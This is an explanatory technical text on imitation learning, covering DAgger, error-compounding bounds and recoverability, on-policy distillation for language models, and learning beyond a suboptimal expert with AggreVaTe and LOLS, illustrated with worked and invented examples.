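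DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the planner acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the first schedule filled the early datasets with thousands of nearly identical pictures of Mario stuck against the same obstacle. If the planner acts now and then, it frees him, which makes the data more varied. The difference is weak evidence for halving, because it is under 2% and halving was the best of the nine rates they tried. When the planner's share fell by 10% each round, the learner was still improving when the experiment ended. DAgger also outperformed SMILe and every version of SEARN they ran, but its best learner covered only about 70% of an average stage.

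The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, from a dataset of about 6,600 words. A classifier that looked at each letter by itself got 82% of letters right. Behaviour cloning added the previous letter as an input and raised accuracy to 83.6%. It trained with the correct previous letter, but in use that letter is the classifier's own guess and may be wrong. DAgger trained with those guesses as inputs and reached 85.5%. SEARN did about as well when it took its largest steps, which had made it unstable in the Mario game. Large steps worked here, and the gain over cloning was small, because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong jump can change everything Mario meets afterwards.

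### The same loop for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Companies often train a small model to copy a stronger one, which is the expert, called the teacher in this literature. Usually the expert writes answers and the learner is fine-tuned on them. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives this kind of fine-tuning from the general objective of matching the expert's probabilities, by keeping only the token that the expert happened to write. This is behaviour cloning and has its usual weakness, which is that the learner is trained to continue the expert's text but in use has to continue its own.

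On-policy distillation has the learner write the text instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea back to DAgger. If the learner makes an error in the third line of a proof, the expert's own proof contains no advice on how to go on from there, but the expert can still give its probabilities for what should follow the error. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write an objective that covers both methods:

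$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; \pi^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a text of $L_y$ tokens generated by the policy $\rho$, $y_{<n}$ is the part before token $n$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the learner with parameters $\theta$. Setting $\rho = \pi^*$ gives training on the expert's text, and setting $\rho = \pi_\theta$ gives on-policy distillation. $D$ measures how far the learner's next-token probabilities are from the expert's. Each update treats the text as fixed, as DAgger does with the states it has collected.

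$D$ is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. At one position in the text, with $v$ running over all possible tokens, they are

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi^*(v)\log\frac{\pi^*(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi^*(v)}$$

Both are zero when the learner matches the expert exactly. When it can't, they favour different compromises. In this invented example, the text so far is "To solve this equation, we", and the expert considers factoring and completing the square equally good:

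| Next word | Expert | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 49% | 96% | 30% |
| complete | 49% | 2% | 30% |
| guess | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Forward KL | | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Forward KL is lower for learner B, because it heavily penalises A for almost ignoring one of the expert's two methods. Reverse KL is lower for learner A, because it penalises B for often writing a word the expert would avoid. A learner too small to handle both methods well might do better by learning only one.

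The expert can return its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, for a short list of likely tokens, or only for the token that the learner wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last option as the most common. It takes little compute but gives the learner less information. If learner B writes "guess", the update depends on $\log(0.02/0.40)$, about −3, which makes "guess" less likely but doesn't identify "factor" or "complete" as the better choice. Song and Zheng point out that such an update does little to directly raise the probability of a good alternative if the learner currently gives it almost none.

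Some methods have the learner and the expert each write part of the text. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, the expert completes explanations that the learner has begun, and the learner's part grows longer each round. Human raters compared 100 of the learner's explanations of unlikely story endings with the expert's. They preferred the learner's explanation in 6 cases after ordinary fine-tuning and in 17 after this training, though they still preferred the expert's in 67. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the expert write corrections one step at a time along the learner's text. Depending on the step length, their method becomes fine-tuning on the expert's text or comes close to on-policy distillation.

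### Whose text works better

Piskorz and colleagues compared training on the learner's text with training on the expert's, holding the rest of the training fixed. The tasks were medical reasoning, science questions and an arithmetic puzzle. In the main experiments, the learner had 1 billion parameters and the experts, which were first trained on the tasks, had 8 billion. The best average accuracy was 72% with the learner's text and 73% with the expert's. The direction of the KL divergence affected accuracy more. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the learner's own text. The learner's text consistently gave better accuracy on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

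These results make on-policy distillation hard to justify as the default, because the learner must generate new text throughout training, whereas the expert's text can be reused. But in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the learner's text worked better than the expert's for both pairs of models on which they compared the two. They used a form of reverse KL, and Piskorz and colleagues also found that the learner's text helps with reverse KL, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

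Zhao and colleagues also found that the learner need not keep writing new answers during training. They had the untrained learner write its answers once and reused them throughout. On competition mathematics, this was more accurate than standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of models, and up to 11.4 times faster. For a learner with 4 billion parameters and an expert with 30 billion, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.9% with new answers and to 57.4% with reused ones. New answers did relatively better when the two models were already similar, which the researchers measured by how many of their 64 most likely next tokens they shared at each position. In a pair with an overlap of 89%, both methods reached 74.1% accuracy. Part of their explanation is that a learner's answers tend to grow longer and stranger during training, until the expert's advice on them is of little use.

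Unlike DAgger, standard on-policy distillation also discards the learner's old text and trains only on its current text. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) tested the effect of this. After 40 updates on a small model's current text, nearly all of the sampled openings from its original answers had become less likely, yet the model still disagreed with the expert about how to continue them. Twenty more updates on fresh text left its accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks at 26.5%, while twenty updates on the original answers raised it to 29.4%. Reusing a batch of recent answers gave only 26.2%, so the benefit came from going back to the early states. DAgger keeps training on those states because it never removes old data from its dataset.

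### Settings for a training run

A reasonable default is to set $\beta$ so that the expert acts alone in the first round and not at all afterwards. Letting the expert act for longer can prevent damage while the learner is still bad, which matters on a physical machine, and it helps if the learner keeps getting stuck in one place. But it hides the learner's mistakes. If the expert makes 1% of the decisions, the learner will get through 300 decisions without help in only about 5% of attempts. For any schedule, Ross and colleagues require the average of $\beta$ over all rounds to approach zero as training goes on.

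For a fixed number of labels, smaller rounds mean more of the labels come from recent learners. They also mean more training, because DAgger retrains on the whole dataset each round. The Mario experiment collected 100,000 labels in 20 rounds, so going through the data once per round meant processing about 1.05 million examples. With 40 rounds of half the size, it would have been about 2.05 million. *Teaching a Moving Student* suggests that a moderate number of rounds gets most of the benefit. With the full set of prompts, accuracy was 19.1% when the learner wrote all 14,080 texts before training, 24.5% when it wrote them in 10 rounds, and 25.6% in 110 rounds. With only 8 prompts, 110 rounds did slightly worse than 10.

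The new labels in each round also help the trainer decide when to stop. Before adding them to the dataset, the trainer can compare them with what the learner did in the same states. This is a fair test if the learner was acting alone, because it has not yet trained on those states. If the disagreement has stopped falling for several rounds, more of the same data probably won't help much. The loss on the accumulated dataset is a poorer guide, since many of its states come from earlier learners whose mistakes the current one no longer makes. Task results are a better measure where they are available, but detecting rare failures takes many attempts. After ten laps without a fall, the true rate could still be about 0.3 falls per lap.

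An earlier learner may be better than the last one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* returns the last learner, while Ross and colleagues return the one that does best in validation. Validation requires some extra attempts, but it protects against a late decline in performance. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, some learners that write out long reasoning before answering improved under on-policy distillation and then collapsed, so their final versions were much worse than their best. During validation, the learner should act alone from ordinary starting states, with $\beta = 0$, because the expert won't be available when the learner is in use.

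## What the guarantees promise, and why the expert is assumed optimal

Validation measures how one learner did in a limited number of attempts, while theorems about imitation learning give an upper limit on the learner's cost in any task that meets their conditions. Nearly all of these limits are relative to the expert's cost, not to the lowest cost any policy could achieve. As Ross and colleagues point out, the learner may never observe the true cost, so a theorem has to be based on how closely the learner copies the expert.

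Two limits are central. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of decisions on which the learner $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ choose different actions, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. For behaviour cloning, $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the expert visits, and

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is instead the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits, then

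$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A low $u$ means mistakes are easy to recover from. The cloning bound comes from Ross and Bagnell, and Ross and colleagues proved the recoverability bound in this general form.

### Why a clone's errors can compound

The cloning bound is easiest to derive for an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. If the learner and the expert each attempt the task and meet the same chance events, they pass through the same states and perform equally well for as long as they choose the same actions. The learner can therefore do worse only in attempts where it disagrees with the expert at some point.

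1. Until the first disagreement, the learner is in states that the expert also visits, so $\epsilon$ describes how often it goes wrong there.
2. Over $T$ decisions, the expected number of disagreements in the expert's states is $T\epsilon$. The probability of at least one is therefore no more than $T\epsilon$.
3. After the first disagreement, the learner may be in states that it never saw in training, and $\epsilon$ gives no information about those. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 for every decision that remains, which adds at most $T$.
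4. A probability of at most $T\epsilon$, multiplied by an extra cost of at most $T$, gives $T^2\epsilon$.

If a clone disagrees with the expert on 1% of the decisions in a 100-decision task, the bound adds $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ to the expert's cost. No policy can cost more than 100 in this task, so the bound is useless. For the bound to add only 2, the clone would have to disagree on just one decision in 5,000.

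The bound is this high partly because it allows for the worst possible timing. A learner that always gets the first decision wrong and all the others right also has $\epsilon = 0.01$, and it could lose all 100 decisions. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe a more even case, in which the learner has the same chance of going wrong at every step and is completely lost after its first error. Its expected extra cost is

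$$T\epsilon + (T-1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + (T-2)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^2 + \dots + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{T-1}$$

For the same numbers, this comes to about 37. That is much less than 100, but 37 times the one mistake expected from a 1% error rate over 100 decisions.

Errors can compound even when the learner is able to recover. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a learner predicts a sequence and uses its own last output as its next input. Their formula fits, for instance, a learner that only has to keep repeating a 0 or a 1. One slip makes its outputs wrong until another slip reverses the error. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, about 29 of 100 outputs are wrong on average.

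### Replacing the learner's decisions one at a time

The proof of the recoverability bound uses a series of imaginary drivers, one for each $k$ from 0 to $T$. The learner makes the first $k$ decisions and the expert makes the rest, so the expert drives throughout when $k = 0$ and the learner does when $k = T$. Increasing $k$ by one replaces one of the expert's decisions with the learner's.

This invented example has three decisions:

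| Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Average total cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | Expert | 0.30 | |
| Learner | Expert | Expert | 0.34 | +0.04 |
| Learner | Learner | Expert | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Learner | Learner | Learner | 0.40 | +0.07 |

The learner costs 0.10 more than the expert, which is the sum of the three changes. In general, if $\pi_{1:k}$ is the combined driver that hands over to the expert after $k$ decisions,

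$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:k}) - J(\pi_{1:k-1})\right]$$

Each bracket compares two drivers that differ in a single decision. In both, the learner makes the first $k-1$ decisions, so both arrive at decision $k$ with the same distribution of states, $d^k_{\hat\pi}$. One then takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's. The expert finishes both attempts. The bracket is therefore a difference between two costs-to-go:

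$$J(\pi_{1:k}) - J(\pi_{1:k-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^k_{\hat\pi}}\left[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\hat\pi) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)\right]$$

The difference in state $s$ is zero if the learner and the expert choose the same action, and at most $u$ if they choose different ones, by the definition of recoverability. Each bracket is therefore at most $u$ times the probability that they disagree at decision $k$. Adding all $T$ brackets gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$.

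For 100 decisions and a disagreement rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 2 if $u = 2$. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, so that $u = 100$, the bound is 100, the same as for cloning and just as useless. With $\epsilon$ and $u$ unchanged, doubling the number of decisions doubles the recoverability bound but quadruples the cloning bound.

This comparison makes interactive learning look slightly better than it is, because the two error rates are measured in different states. A cloned policy may disagree with the expert on 1% of decisions in the states the expert visits and on 20% in the states it reaches itself. With $u = 2$ and 100 decisions, a rate of 20% would put the recoverability bound at 40. The bound is low only if the learner's error rate is low in the states it reaches, and cloning does nothing to control that rate.

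### How DAgger controls the error rate

Ross and colleagues use an idea from online learning to show that DAgger does control it. In online learning, a program must choose a policy in each round before it receives that round's loss. Its regret is its average loss over all the rounds, minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

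Suppose for simplicity that the learner always acts alone. Its loss in each round is its disagreement with the expert in the states it has just reached. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy over all $N$ rounds, and let $\gamma_N$ be the regret. The average loss of the successive learners is then at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so at least one learner has an error rate in its own states of no more than $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives

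$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + uT\gamma_N$$

The regret falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so after about $uT$ rounds the last term no longer grows with the horizon.

The guarantee covers the best learner in the sequence, or one drawn from it at random, but not necessarily the last one, which is a theoretical reason for choosing among the learners by validation. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that few projects would attempt. With unlimited attempts in every round, the number is on the order of $uT$, which is 200 for $T = 100$ and $u = 2$. With only a few attempts per round, it rises to the order of $u^2T^2$, or 40,000, before constant factors. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds to get their results on the kart track and in Mario. The guarantee for their earlier method, SMILe, requires on the order of $T^2\log T$ rounds, about 46,000 for the same horizon. These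 figures show how the required effort grows with the length of the task, but they are of little use for planning a training run. The proof also assumes strongly convex losses, which deep networks generally don't have, so it doesn't cover them.

More rounds can't reduce $\epsilon_N$ below the error of the best policy the learner can represent. For example, if the expert swerves left and right equally often at the bend with the hidden rival, even the learner's best policy will disagree with the expert half the time there. The guarantee still holds in that case, but with a large $\epsilon_N$.

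### How the expert's skill at recovering enters

The expert's ability to finish the task from wherever the learner has got to enters the recoverability bound through $u$, not as a direct requirement. If the kart goes straight on at the hairpin and the expert then needs six decisions to get back to the track, the mistake adds 6 to the cost. If the expert spins on the grass and never gets back, the same mistake adds nearly 100, because 100 decisions remain. On a lap of 300 decisions with a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound adds 18 if $u = 6$. If $u = 100$, it adds 300, the cost of spending the whole lap off the track.

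A ditch that no driver could get out of would raise $u$ just as much, so we can't tell from $u$ whether the expert is bad at recovering or the task makes recovery impossible. Once the kart is in the ditch, every action leads to the same loss, so further mistakes add nothing and the whole loss comes from the action that put it there.

Ross and colleagues describe two situations in which $u$ is small. In the first, the cost counts disagreements with the expert, as in reading handwriting when the expert's answers are the correct letters. A single wrong action adds at most 1, because the expert then takes over and makes no further errors. In the second, the expert soon returns to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake. If the extra cost of a mistake starts at 1 and halves with each decision, the total is at most $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$.

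Because $u$ is the cost of the worst mistake in any state the learner might reach, a single cliff beside the road makes it large, even if mistakes elsewhere do little harm. The equation in the proof is tighter because it averages over the mistakes the learner actually makes. Suppose that 99% of a learner's disagreements cost 0.5 each and 1% cost 100. With 100 decisions and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound adds 100, but the true extra cost is about 1.5.

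### What optimality contributes

Neither proof requires an optimal expert. The cloning proof relies on identical behaviour having identical costs. The replacement proof requires someone to finish each attempt, but not to do it well. Even if the expert were a mediocre driver, "the expert's cost plus 2" would still be a valid limit on the learner's cost.

A learner can do better than a weak expert. In the three-decision example, letting the learner make the second decision lowered the cost by 0.01. If the expert's action were the best one in every state, replacing it with the learner's could only leave the cost unchanged or raise it.

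Optimality matters because it makes the expert's cost worth matching. Writing $J_{\min}$ for the lowest cost that any policy can achieve,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J_{\min} = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J_{\min}}_{\text{the expert's share}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)}_{\text{the learner's share}}$$

Suppose the expert's task loss is 10, the best possible policy's is 4, and the guarantee is that imitation adds at most 2. The learner's loss may then be as high as 12, which is 8 above the optimum. The expert accounts for 6 of that 8, and better copying can remove only the other 2. If the expert is optimal, its share is zero, so a guarantee of nearly matching the expert is also a guarantee of nearly solving the task. The assumption is probably popular in large part because it gives researchers this much stronger guarantee and spares them from estimating the expert's share, which usually requires knowing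 the optimum.

However, a better expert doesn't always produce a better learner, because it may be harder to copy. In the clinic study by Gawas and colleagues, the learner trained by interactive imitation had a cost 658 higher than its expert's when the expert had perfect foresight, but only 27 higher when the expert was a weaker one that planned for 30 possible futures.

Recoverability can reverse the ranking in the same way. Imagine a cautious driver who incurs a cost of 10 and keeps far enough from the barriers that $u = 2$, and a racing driver who incurs a cost of 4 but passes so close to them that $u = 20$. With 100 decisions and a disagreement rate of 1%, the learner's cost is guaranteed to be at most 12 with the cautious driver and 24 with the racing driver. A learner that imitates the racing driver might still do better in practice, but someone who needs a guarantee would choose the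 cautious driver, even if the racing driver is optimal.

### When being able to ask the expert helps

Both bounds take the error rate as given, but in practice it depends on how much data the learner has. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) therefore studied how close to the expert any method can get with $n$ attempts, in tasks with a finite number of states, $S$, where the expert may follow a different rule at each step. Up to constant factors, cloning from $n$ recordings of a deterministic expert adds at most $ST^2/n$ to the expected cost. No method can improve on this in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during all $n$ attempts.

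Their proof uses a task in which only the expert's action earns a reward in each state. That action also moves the learner to a new state drawn at random, while any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner gets no reward for the rest of the attempt. One of the randomly drawn states is common and the others are rare, each with a probability of $1/(n+1)$ at every step, where $n$ is the number of recordings. The chance that a particular rare state never appears at a particular step in the recordings is about 37%. If the learner later meets that state at that step, it has to guess what the expert would do.

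Queries don't help, because the learner can ask only about the state it is in. If it departs from the expert's action, it spends the rest of the attempt in the dead end, where the answers are useless. It learns most by following the expert every time, which produces the same data as $n$ recordings. This argument would not hold with a simulator that could start from any state, because the learner could then visit the rare states and ask about each of them.

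The expert in this task is optimal, since only its actions earn reward, but it can't get out of the dead end. An optimal expert is therefore not enough to stop errors from compounding, even if the learner can query it throughout training.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) then assumed, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, that the expert can recover. With queries, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's falls to about $uST/n$. Without queries, it can still be as high as $ST^2/n$. To show this, they gave the dead end a single exit action, which the expert could use to leave at once. The expert never goes there in its own attempts, so its recordings don't show which action is the exit. If there are at least as many actions as decisions, a learner with only recordings will probably fail to find it. A learner that can query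 the expert may fall into the dead end during training and ask which action is the exit.

The table below shows these results for 50 states, 100 decisions and 10,000 attempts. It omits constant and logarithmic factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| What the learner has | Can the expert recover? | Worst-case extra cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | No | $ST^2/n$ | 50 |
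| Queries | No | $ST^2/n$ | 50 |
| Recordings only | Yes, with $u = 2$ | $ST^2/n$ | 50 |
| Queries | Yes, with $u = 2$ | $uST/n$ | 1 |
| Recordings and exact knowledge of what each action leads to | Not required | at most $ST^{3/2}/n$ | 5 |

The last row comes from the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues. A learner that knows exactly how the task responds to its actions can work out which unfamiliar states it would reach and how often, then choose actions so that its visits to those states match the expert's. An accurate simulator can therefore make up for some of what a learner loses when it has no expert to ask.

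A later result seems to undermine the case for queries. According to Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive learning disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. More precisely, no interactive method can improve on learning from recordings for every class of policies, though queries may still help in particular tasks.

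The difference from the earlier results comes partly from how many rules the learner has to learn. If the expert follows a separate rule at each step, a recording of 100 decisions contains one example of each rule. If the expert follows one rule throughout, as real experts often do, the same recording contains 100 examples of it. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) analyze experts whose choices follow a linear formula. The guaranteed limit on a clone's extra cost grows with $T^2$ when each step has its own formula, but only with $T$ when all steps share one. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ still holds, but with a shared rule $\epsilon$ depends on $T$. Doubling the horizon also doubles the number of examples in each recording, which roughly halves $\epsilon$, so the bound doubles instead of quadrupling.

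These guarantees are much weaker when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which errors then compound again. Even an expert that reports the value of each action doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a few queries for these values can make the amount of data needed independent of the complexity of the learner's policy class, but only if the learner can represent the expert's policy.

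Unreliable answers also strengthen the case for interaction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose answer is sometimes replaced by an action from a different policy. According to Viano and colleagues, any method that only copies recorded actions from such an expert needs an exponentially large amount of data in the worst case, and an interactive method avoids this. In this setting, the learner benefits from queries because the expert is imperfect.

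Viano and colleagues add a case in which the learner needs queries even though the expert is optimal. Some learners estimate how good each action is and derive their policy from those estimates instead of copying the expert's choices directly. Suppose going left and going right are equally good openings, and the expert always goes left, so its recordings never show what to do after going right. A learner that gives both openings the same value will go right half the time, and then it has to guess. Viano and colleagues construct an example with only three states and two decisions, each earning up to 1. They prove that such learners can fall short of an optimal expert by at least 0.25 in this example, no matter how many recordings they have.

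### A theorem that does require an optimal expert

A theorem that assumes an optimal expert may still hold without that assumption. In an appendix to the same paper, Viano and colleagues prove that one result does fail without it. Their main algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions and uses them to choose among candidate value functions. A value function is the cost-to-go with rewards in place of costs. If the expert's true value function is among the candidates, OVI's guarantee holds whether or not the expert is optimal.

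Optimality becomes necessary when they relax this condition and let the candidates include only a stand-in for the true function. The stand-in has to meet three requirements in every state:

- The actions that the expert sometimes takes all have the highest score.
- Those scores are at least as high as the actions' true values.
- The scores of actions that the expert never takes are no higher than their true values.

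The simplest stand-in gives the maximum possible score to every action the expert ever takes in a state and zero to all others. A researcher can build it from a list of candidate policies without knowing the rewards. If the expert is optimal, the learner loses nothing by treating the expert's actions as equal, because an optimal expert chooses at random only between equally good actions. A worse expert may sometimes take a bad action, which the stand-in scores as highly as the good ones.

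The proof uses a task with one state and two actions. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the state never changes. The expert takes the better action 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions it earns 90 on average, while an optimal policy would earn 100. Because the expert sometimes takes each action, a stand-in that gives both the maximum score meets all three requirements. Suppose this is the learner's only candidate. A policy based on these scores can't favour either action, so the learner chooses each half the time and earns 50. For $T$ decisions, the shortfall is

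$$0.9T - 0.5T = 0.4T$$

This is 40 for 100 decisions, and it grows in proportion to the horizon. Unlimited queries don't help, because the learner can use the answers only to choose between candidates, and it has just one. If the expert were optimal, it would never take the worse action, and the same stand-in would break the third requirement, because the worse action would score 100 but its true value at the first decision would be 99.

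The theorem applies only to learners that derive their policies from value functions in this way. It also depends on the relaxed condition, because the 90/10 expert's true value function distinguishes the two actions at the first decision, giving 90.1 for the better one and 89.1 for the other. The expert must also choose at random. If it always took the worse action, the simplest stand-in would give the top score to that action alone, and the learner would match the expert by copying its mistake.

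A learner that counted the expert's answers could almost certainly identify the expert's preferred action after a few dozen queries. If it copied the expert's 90/10 split, it would earn about 90. If it always took the preferred action, it would earn 100 and outperform the expert.

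## When the expert is worse than the best possible policy

An expert can complete a task on every attempt and still do it badly. For example, a driver who keeps to the middle of the track finishes every lap, but takes four seconds longer than the racing line would allow. Asking this driver to label more states won't teach the learner to drive the faster line.

### What the problem looks like in training

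The learner's agreement with the expert keeps rising, but its task score levels off near the expert's. In this invented training run, the expert averages 64.0 seconds a lap:

| Round | Agreement with the expert | Learner's average lap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 71.0 seconds |
| 5 | 95% | 66.2 seconds |
| 10 | 98% | 64.3 seconds |
| 20 | 99.5% | 64.1 seconds |

Between rounds 10 and 20, the learner eliminates three quarters of its remaining disagreements with the expert but gains only 0.2 seconds. If it had been unable to reproduce the expert's behaviour, its agreement would have levelled off too.

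An optimal expert would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't prove that the expert is poor. The trainer also needs a bound on the best possible score, or a stronger driver to compare with. Another test is to change one of the expert's decisions and let the expert finish the lap. If some changes reliably reduce the lap time, the expert isn't optimal.

### Learning from the cost of actions

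Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, built a training method on the same kind of trial. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), resembles DAgger, but it collects the cost of actions instead of the expert's choices:

1. Start an attempt and pick one of its $T$ decisions at random.
2. Let the learner act until that decision. In the first round, the expert does this part.
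3. Take a trial action, which may be a random one.
4. Let the expert finish the attempt, and record the total cost from the trial action onwards.
5. Add the state, the time, the action and the cost to the dataset.
6. After a batch of attempts, retrain the learner on all the data so far to choose actions with a low cost, and start the next round.

A simple way to retrain the learner is to fit a model that predicts the cost of each action, and have the learner take the action with the lowest predicted cost. The recorded cost is a sample of the expert's cost-to-go, $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$.

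This information is expensive. One lap of 300 decisions gives DAgger 300 answers from the expert, but it gives AggreVaTe a single cost.

In return, AggreVaTe measures how serious each mistake is. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, and Ross and Bagnell describe how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. If the learner drives off the edge, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner that minimises disagreements might therefore learn to drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe would record a very high cost for the action that took the car over the edge.

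AggreVaTe can also produce a learner that is better than its expert. Suppose the learner has enough data to find the cheapest action in every state, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards:

$$\hat\pi(s) = \arg\min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

Replacing the expert's decisions with the learner's one at a time, as in the proof of the recoverability bound, now never raises the cost. It lowers the cost whenever the learner reaches a state where the expert's choice isn't the lowest-cost action. The same step is called policy improvement in reinforcement learning.

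For example, suppose the careful driver loses 0.1 seconds at each of ten bends by braking too early. If the learner brakes later at one bend and the driver then takes over, the lap is 0.1 seconds shorter. AggreVaTe can detect this improvement, and a learner that brakes later at all ten bends saves one second.

Saving the other three seconds requires a racing line, where the kart swings to the outside of the road before a bend and then cuts across to the inside. But when the careful driver takes over after the swing, he steers back to the middle, so the swing only makes the lap longer and always looks like a mistake in AggreVaTe's data. The method can find improvements that help even if the expert makes every later decision, but it misses plans that need several decisions in a row that the expert wouldn't make.

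### How a small difference can hide a large one

Chang and colleagues use a task with two decisions to show how much an expert can hide. The first decision is between actions $a$ and $b$, and the expert chooses $a$. If the expert finishes the attempt, the loss is 1 after $a$ and $1+\varepsilon$ after $b$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The second decision looks the same to the learner whichever action came first. These losses fit their argument:

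| First action | Then $c$, the expert's choice | Then $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $1$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| $b$ | $1+\varepsilon$ | $0$ |

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the expert finishes every attempt. At the first decision, the learner sees a loss of 1 for $a$ and 1.01 for $b$, so it learns to choose $a$. At the second, it finds that $d$ is slightly better than $c$. Its final loss is 0.99, which is 0.01 lower than the expert's. If it changed only its first action to $b$, its loss would be zero.

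The learner would discover this if it sometimes finished the attempt itself. Once it has learned to choose $d$, its own attempts have a loss of 0.99 after $a$ and 0 after $b$. If the expert and the learner each finish half of the attempts, the average loss is 0.995 after $a$ and 0.505 after $b$, so $b$ is clearly better.

An expert that is much better than the learner can also mislead it. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road to the same place. The expert can drive the short road, but no policy available to the learner can. Because the expert finishes every attempt safely, the short road looks better. The learner takes it and eventually falls off, although it could have driven the long road safely.

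### LOLS

Chang and colleagues therefore let both the expert and the learner finish attempts. Their algorithm is LOLS, for Locally Optimal Learning to Search. In their terms, the roll-in policy is the one that acts until the state under study, and the roll-out policy finishes the attempt from there. For each training example, such as a sentence to parse, LOLS does the following:

1. Roll in with the current learner to the first decision.
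2. Try every available action there. After each one, the expert finishes the attempt with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. Whoever starts a roll-out completes it.
3. Record how much worse each action's final loss is than that of the best action.
4. Repeat this for every other decision in the attempt.
5. Update the learner to prefer the cheaper actions, and go on to the next example.

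The theory covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds, though Chang and colleagues say keeping the most recent one is enough in practice. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 and found that the exact value made little difference. The method requires many roll-outs. A parser that takes 40 actions to process a sentence, with up to three choices for each action, may need 120 roll-outs for it.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the expert is. If the learner predicts well which actions lead to good results, it will either be about as good as the expert and nearly locally optimal, or substantially better than the expert. A policy is locally optimal if changing any single decision would not improve its result.

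The "or" matters because the theorem limits a weighted sum of two quantities. With $\beta = 0.5$, the sum is half the learner's extra loss compared with the expert's, plus half the total improvement available from single changes. Suppose this sum can be at most 1. If the learner only matches the expert, single changes can offer a total improvement of at most 2, but if its loss is 10 lower than the expert's, that limit rises to 12. A learner trained with a very bad expert may therefore be much better than the expert and still far from locally optimal.

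Mixed roll-outs can also leave an error that more data won't remove. For example, one action might have a loss of 0 if the expert completes the roll-out and 1 if the learner does, while another action has the opposite losses. With an even mix, both average 0.5, so the learner can't tell which to prefer, even though one of them would have zero loss if the same policy always completed the roll-out.

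#### Why local improvement can take so long

Even a locally optimal policy may be impractical to reach. Chang and colleagues consider a method that is given the exact cost of every policy one decision away from the current one, and always moves to the best of them. With two actions per decision, a policy can be written as a string of zeros and ones. For three decisions, they construct costs that lead the method from 000 to 001, 011, 111 and then 110. It makes four updates, although the first and last policies differ in only two decisions.

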